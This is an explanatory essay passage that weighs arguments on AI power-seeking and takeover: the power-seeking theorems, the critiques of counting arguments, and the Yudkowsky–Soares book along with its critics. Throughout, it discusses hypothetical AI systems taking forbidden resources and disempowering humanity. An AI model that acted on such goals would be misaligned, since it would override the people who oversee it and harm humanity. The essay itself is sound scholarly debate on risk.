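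Turner himself came to doubt that much about real systems can be inferred from the 2021 theorems. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that rewards in training strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that this need not make a network seek reward. A trained network may therefore be nothing like the optimal agent in the theorems. He also wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper, in case it misled people into using optimal policies to predict what training produces.

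Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a related use of counting in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They noted that far more networks fit the training data but fail on new examples than succeed on both, yet training usually finds networks that succeed on both. They argued that counting possible goals could be just as misleading.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that agents' goals are random. He found that rational agents would lean towards keeping their desires unchanged and keeping more choices open, but would have no general bias towards gaining resources. He thinks this only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that power-seeking theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity.

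These objections weaken the theorems more than they weaken the original idea. A company's AI could earn more profit with more money to invest, and we can see this without counting goals. If developers train systems to achieve ambitious results over long periods, resources will help with most of what those systems are built to do. Whether a system would take resources its owners had forbidden it to take is much less certain, since training can also teach it limits on how it pursues a goal.

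### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combined both arguments in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that training will give a superhuman AI goals that nobody intended and nobody can predict. Almost any such goal, they argue, would be easier to achieve with the matter and energy that people depend on, and without people who might interfere. They don't claim to know how the AI would defeat humanity, just as someone playing a top chess program doesn't know how they will lose.

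In a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that the book assumes a sudden leap in AI abilities that would make lessons from weaker systems useless, but barely argues for this assumption. Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that their case doesn't need a sudden leap. In their view, methods that work on an AI too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, even if AI abilities grow gradually.

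The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones. An AI with somewhat wrong goals might have no reason to attempt a takeover. If it were risk-averse, for instance, it might prefer a modest but secure share of resources to a gamble on getting everything.

The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. A chess program's opponent has agreed to play, can't call for help or unplug the computer, and can study thousands of the program's past games. An AI in conflict with humanity would face many opponents, under rules that either side might change, with no record of similar contests. A large enough advantage could outweigh these differences, but nobody has measured such an advantage, and the rating of the Go program KataGo did not predict how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

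The prediction that a strong optimizer will achieve its goals is a conditional forecast, not an invariant. Energy conservation limits a gas whatever its molecules do, but the forecast about an AI holds only if the system pursues long-term outcomes, if resources or survival would help it enough to justify the risk, and if it is stronger than whatever opposes it. A useful invariant must still hold after more training, and this forecast doesn't meet that requirement because training could change whether the system pursues long-term outcomes.

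A conditional forecast can still be a good reason for caution. The 1946 calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was reassuring because the result was safe even under pessimistic assumptions. Equally pessimistic assumptions about the goals and strength of a superhuman AI lead to catastrophe. This doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, but it means that nobody can yet rule it out with a calculation like the one from 1946.
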